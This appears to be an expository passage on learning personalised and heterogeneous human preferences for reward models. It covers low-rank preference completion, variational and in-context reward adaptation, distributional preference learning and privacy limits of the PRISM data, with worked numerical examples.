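Many people don't fit neatly into types, so a more flexible model gives each option a few features and each user a weight for each feature. Suppose A has 3 units of accuracy and 1 of brevity, and B has 1 and 2. A user with weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity gives A a score of 3.5 and B a score of 2, and chooses A 82% of the time. Another user with weights of 0.2 and 1 gives them scores of 1.6 and 2.2, and chooses A 35% of the time. Fitting the model to the comparisons estimates both the features and the weights, so the analyst doesn't have to name the features.

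The resulting table has one row per user and one column per option, and its rank is low, at most the number of features. A population with r types is a special case, since its table has only r different rows.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, show how many comparisons such a table needs. With d₁ users, d₂ options and rank r, each user has to make about

r(1 + d₂/d₁)

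comparisons, and this is also sufficient up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 users, 100 options and rank 5, that is 5 × 1.1 = 5.5 comparisons per user, or 5,500 in total. The total equals the number of unknowns, which are five weights for each user and five features for each option.

At this size, the logarithmic factors in the proof of sufficiency multiply 5.5 by about 49, which gives 270 comparisons per user before any constant. By Park and colleagues' count, modelling each user separately would take r d₂ ln d₂, or about 2,300. Recruiting more users helps estimate the options' features, but each user must still answer at least r comparisons, because a person's weights can be estimated only from their own answers.

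Park and colleagues fit the table by alternating between two easier problems. They find the best weights for each user with the options' features fixed, then update the features with the weights fixed. Their guarantee covers the average error over the whole table, so the estimates for a particular user could still be poor. Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025) address this in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* by bounding the error of every entry and deriving measures of uncertainty for individuals' rankings as well as the group's.

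### Reward models that adapt to one person

In language model training, the options are responses that nobody has compared before, so a personalised reward model has to account for the text as well as the user's tastes. There is rarely enough data to train a separate model for each user, which would be the simplest approach. *EXACT* (2026) reports that PRISM users made about 19.5 comparisons each on average. For ten of these users, it tested reward models that added a small set of weights for each user to a shared language model. These reward models predicted 50% to 59% of choices correctly, depending on the language model, compared with 50% for guessing.

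In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) instead train one model for everyone. One part estimates a hidden variable, a short list of numbers that represents a user's tastes, from a few of that user's comparisons. The other part uses this variable to score responses. The method requires answers to be grouped by person, but it doesn't require the person's identity. It can also select the questions that would reveal most about a new user. Poddar and colleagues report improvements of 10% to 25% over earlier methods in language tasks with conflicting preferences.

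*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* has results for real participants. It uses data from 42 people who made between 60 and 200 choices each between pairs of foods, knowing that they would receive one of the two foods in the chosen pair at random. The researchers trained a small language model on most of the participants and tested it on the others, giving it a few of the new group's choices as examples:

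| Examples from the new group | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times help because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. In the model behind the method, a decision takes 0.25 units of time on average when two options are equally good, and 0.19 when their scores differ by 2. Response times might also help separate indecision from error, although careless clicking is fast too and could look like a strong preference.

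These accuracies are modest, and the task was easier than judging text. The participants had already rated every food, and the model used those ratings as input, so it mainly had to learn how each group handled risk. The researchers also treated the new participants as a single type, so the results do not show how well the model adapts to one individual.

The paper also claims that adapting to unseen users from their choices alone is fundamentally impossible. But its proof covers only a simplified architecture that decodes a user's answers with one fixed linear rule. If the user follows Bradley–Terry and the features of the responses vary enough, an ordinary fit to many of that user's choices would recover their preferences.

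Another approach predicts preferences from facts about the user. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, combine attributes such as age and education with features of the response. Twenty attributes and 4,096 features would require 81,920 weights, one for each combination, but 12,348 numbers are enough if the table of weights has rank 3. The model can predict the preferences of people who have never compared anything, for example when the training data came from college students but the users will be young children. However, it assumes that people with the same attributes have the same tastes.

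### When nobody recorded who answered

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs no information about users. If it gives a response a wide distribution of scores, something missing from the data probably affects how people judge that response.

In one of their simulations, options have positions from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its position. From 0.8 upwards, the utility is either twice the position or zero, with equal probability. An option at 0.9 is worth either 1.8 or nothing, so it beats both an option at 0.1 and one at 0.7 half the time. Yet the option at 0.7 always beats the one at 0.1. No single score for the option at 0.9 can explain these results, but a wide distribution can, and the method correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

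Those options could have two values because users disagree, because each user is inconsistent, or because tastes changed halfway through the study, and the comparisons do not show which. For a single pair, an entry of 0.5 does not even show whether the distributions are wide, because two equal averages give 0.5 whatever the spread.

Its summary measure, r², is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. In the HH-RLHF test described earlier, the version with means and standard deviations gave 0.53 for the mixed data. The version with ten possible scores gave 0.63 for helpfulness alone, 0.53 for harmlessness alone and 0.41 for the mixed data. Both versions gave the mixed data their lowest value, but the first version's value for mixed data was the same as the second's for harmlessness alone. An r² is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other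 data sets analysed in the same way.

The method also cannot predict what a particular user prefers, as Poddar and colleagues point out. It could still help an analyst decide which questions to repeat. If a response has a wide distribution, asking a few dozen known users about it again would show whether they disagree with one another or change their own answers.

### Privacy, thin data and shared decisions

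Repeats and learned types require only a code that links one person's answers, whereas Lee and colleagues' model needs personal attributes. But a code does not guarantee privacy, because someone's answers to moral or political questions can reveal a lot about them. Deleting the codes would protect users better but make it impossible to study long-term drift in individuals. In their later study, Kirk and colleagues could follow people's stated preferences over two years only because they could link participants to their earlier PRISM profiles.

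Public data of this kind are scarce. *PEARL* (2026), a study of how to choose responses for individual users, describes PRISM as the only public data set that combines lasting user codes, preference profiles, numerical ratings and several responses per prompt. After leaving out near-ties and prompts with fewer than four responses, it kept 5,011 of PRISM's 27,151 interactions, or about three per participant. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used 1,287 PRISM users with about six conversations each. It set aside half of each user's data for testing, which left about three conversations for learning that user's tastes. Splitting these again by date, to allow for drift, would leave very few conversations in each period.

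A personalised model may also learn the wrong thing from accurate answers. Kirk and colleagues warn that users reward some traits in short evaluations even though the long-term consequences of those traits raise serious concerns.

Personalisation lets a language model give different people different answers, but some decisions apply to everyone. A leaderboard has one ranking, and a developer needs one policy on which requests to refuse. In the 60/40 table, an analyst who knew which users belong to the 60% would still have to decide whether A, the majority's favourite, should beat B, which everyone ranks first or second.

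Aiyer and Shao take average utility as the target without arguing that it is the right one. Their method also requires every user to have the same β. If some users are simply more consistent than others, the method will treat their preferences as stronger, and repeated answers cannot correct this.
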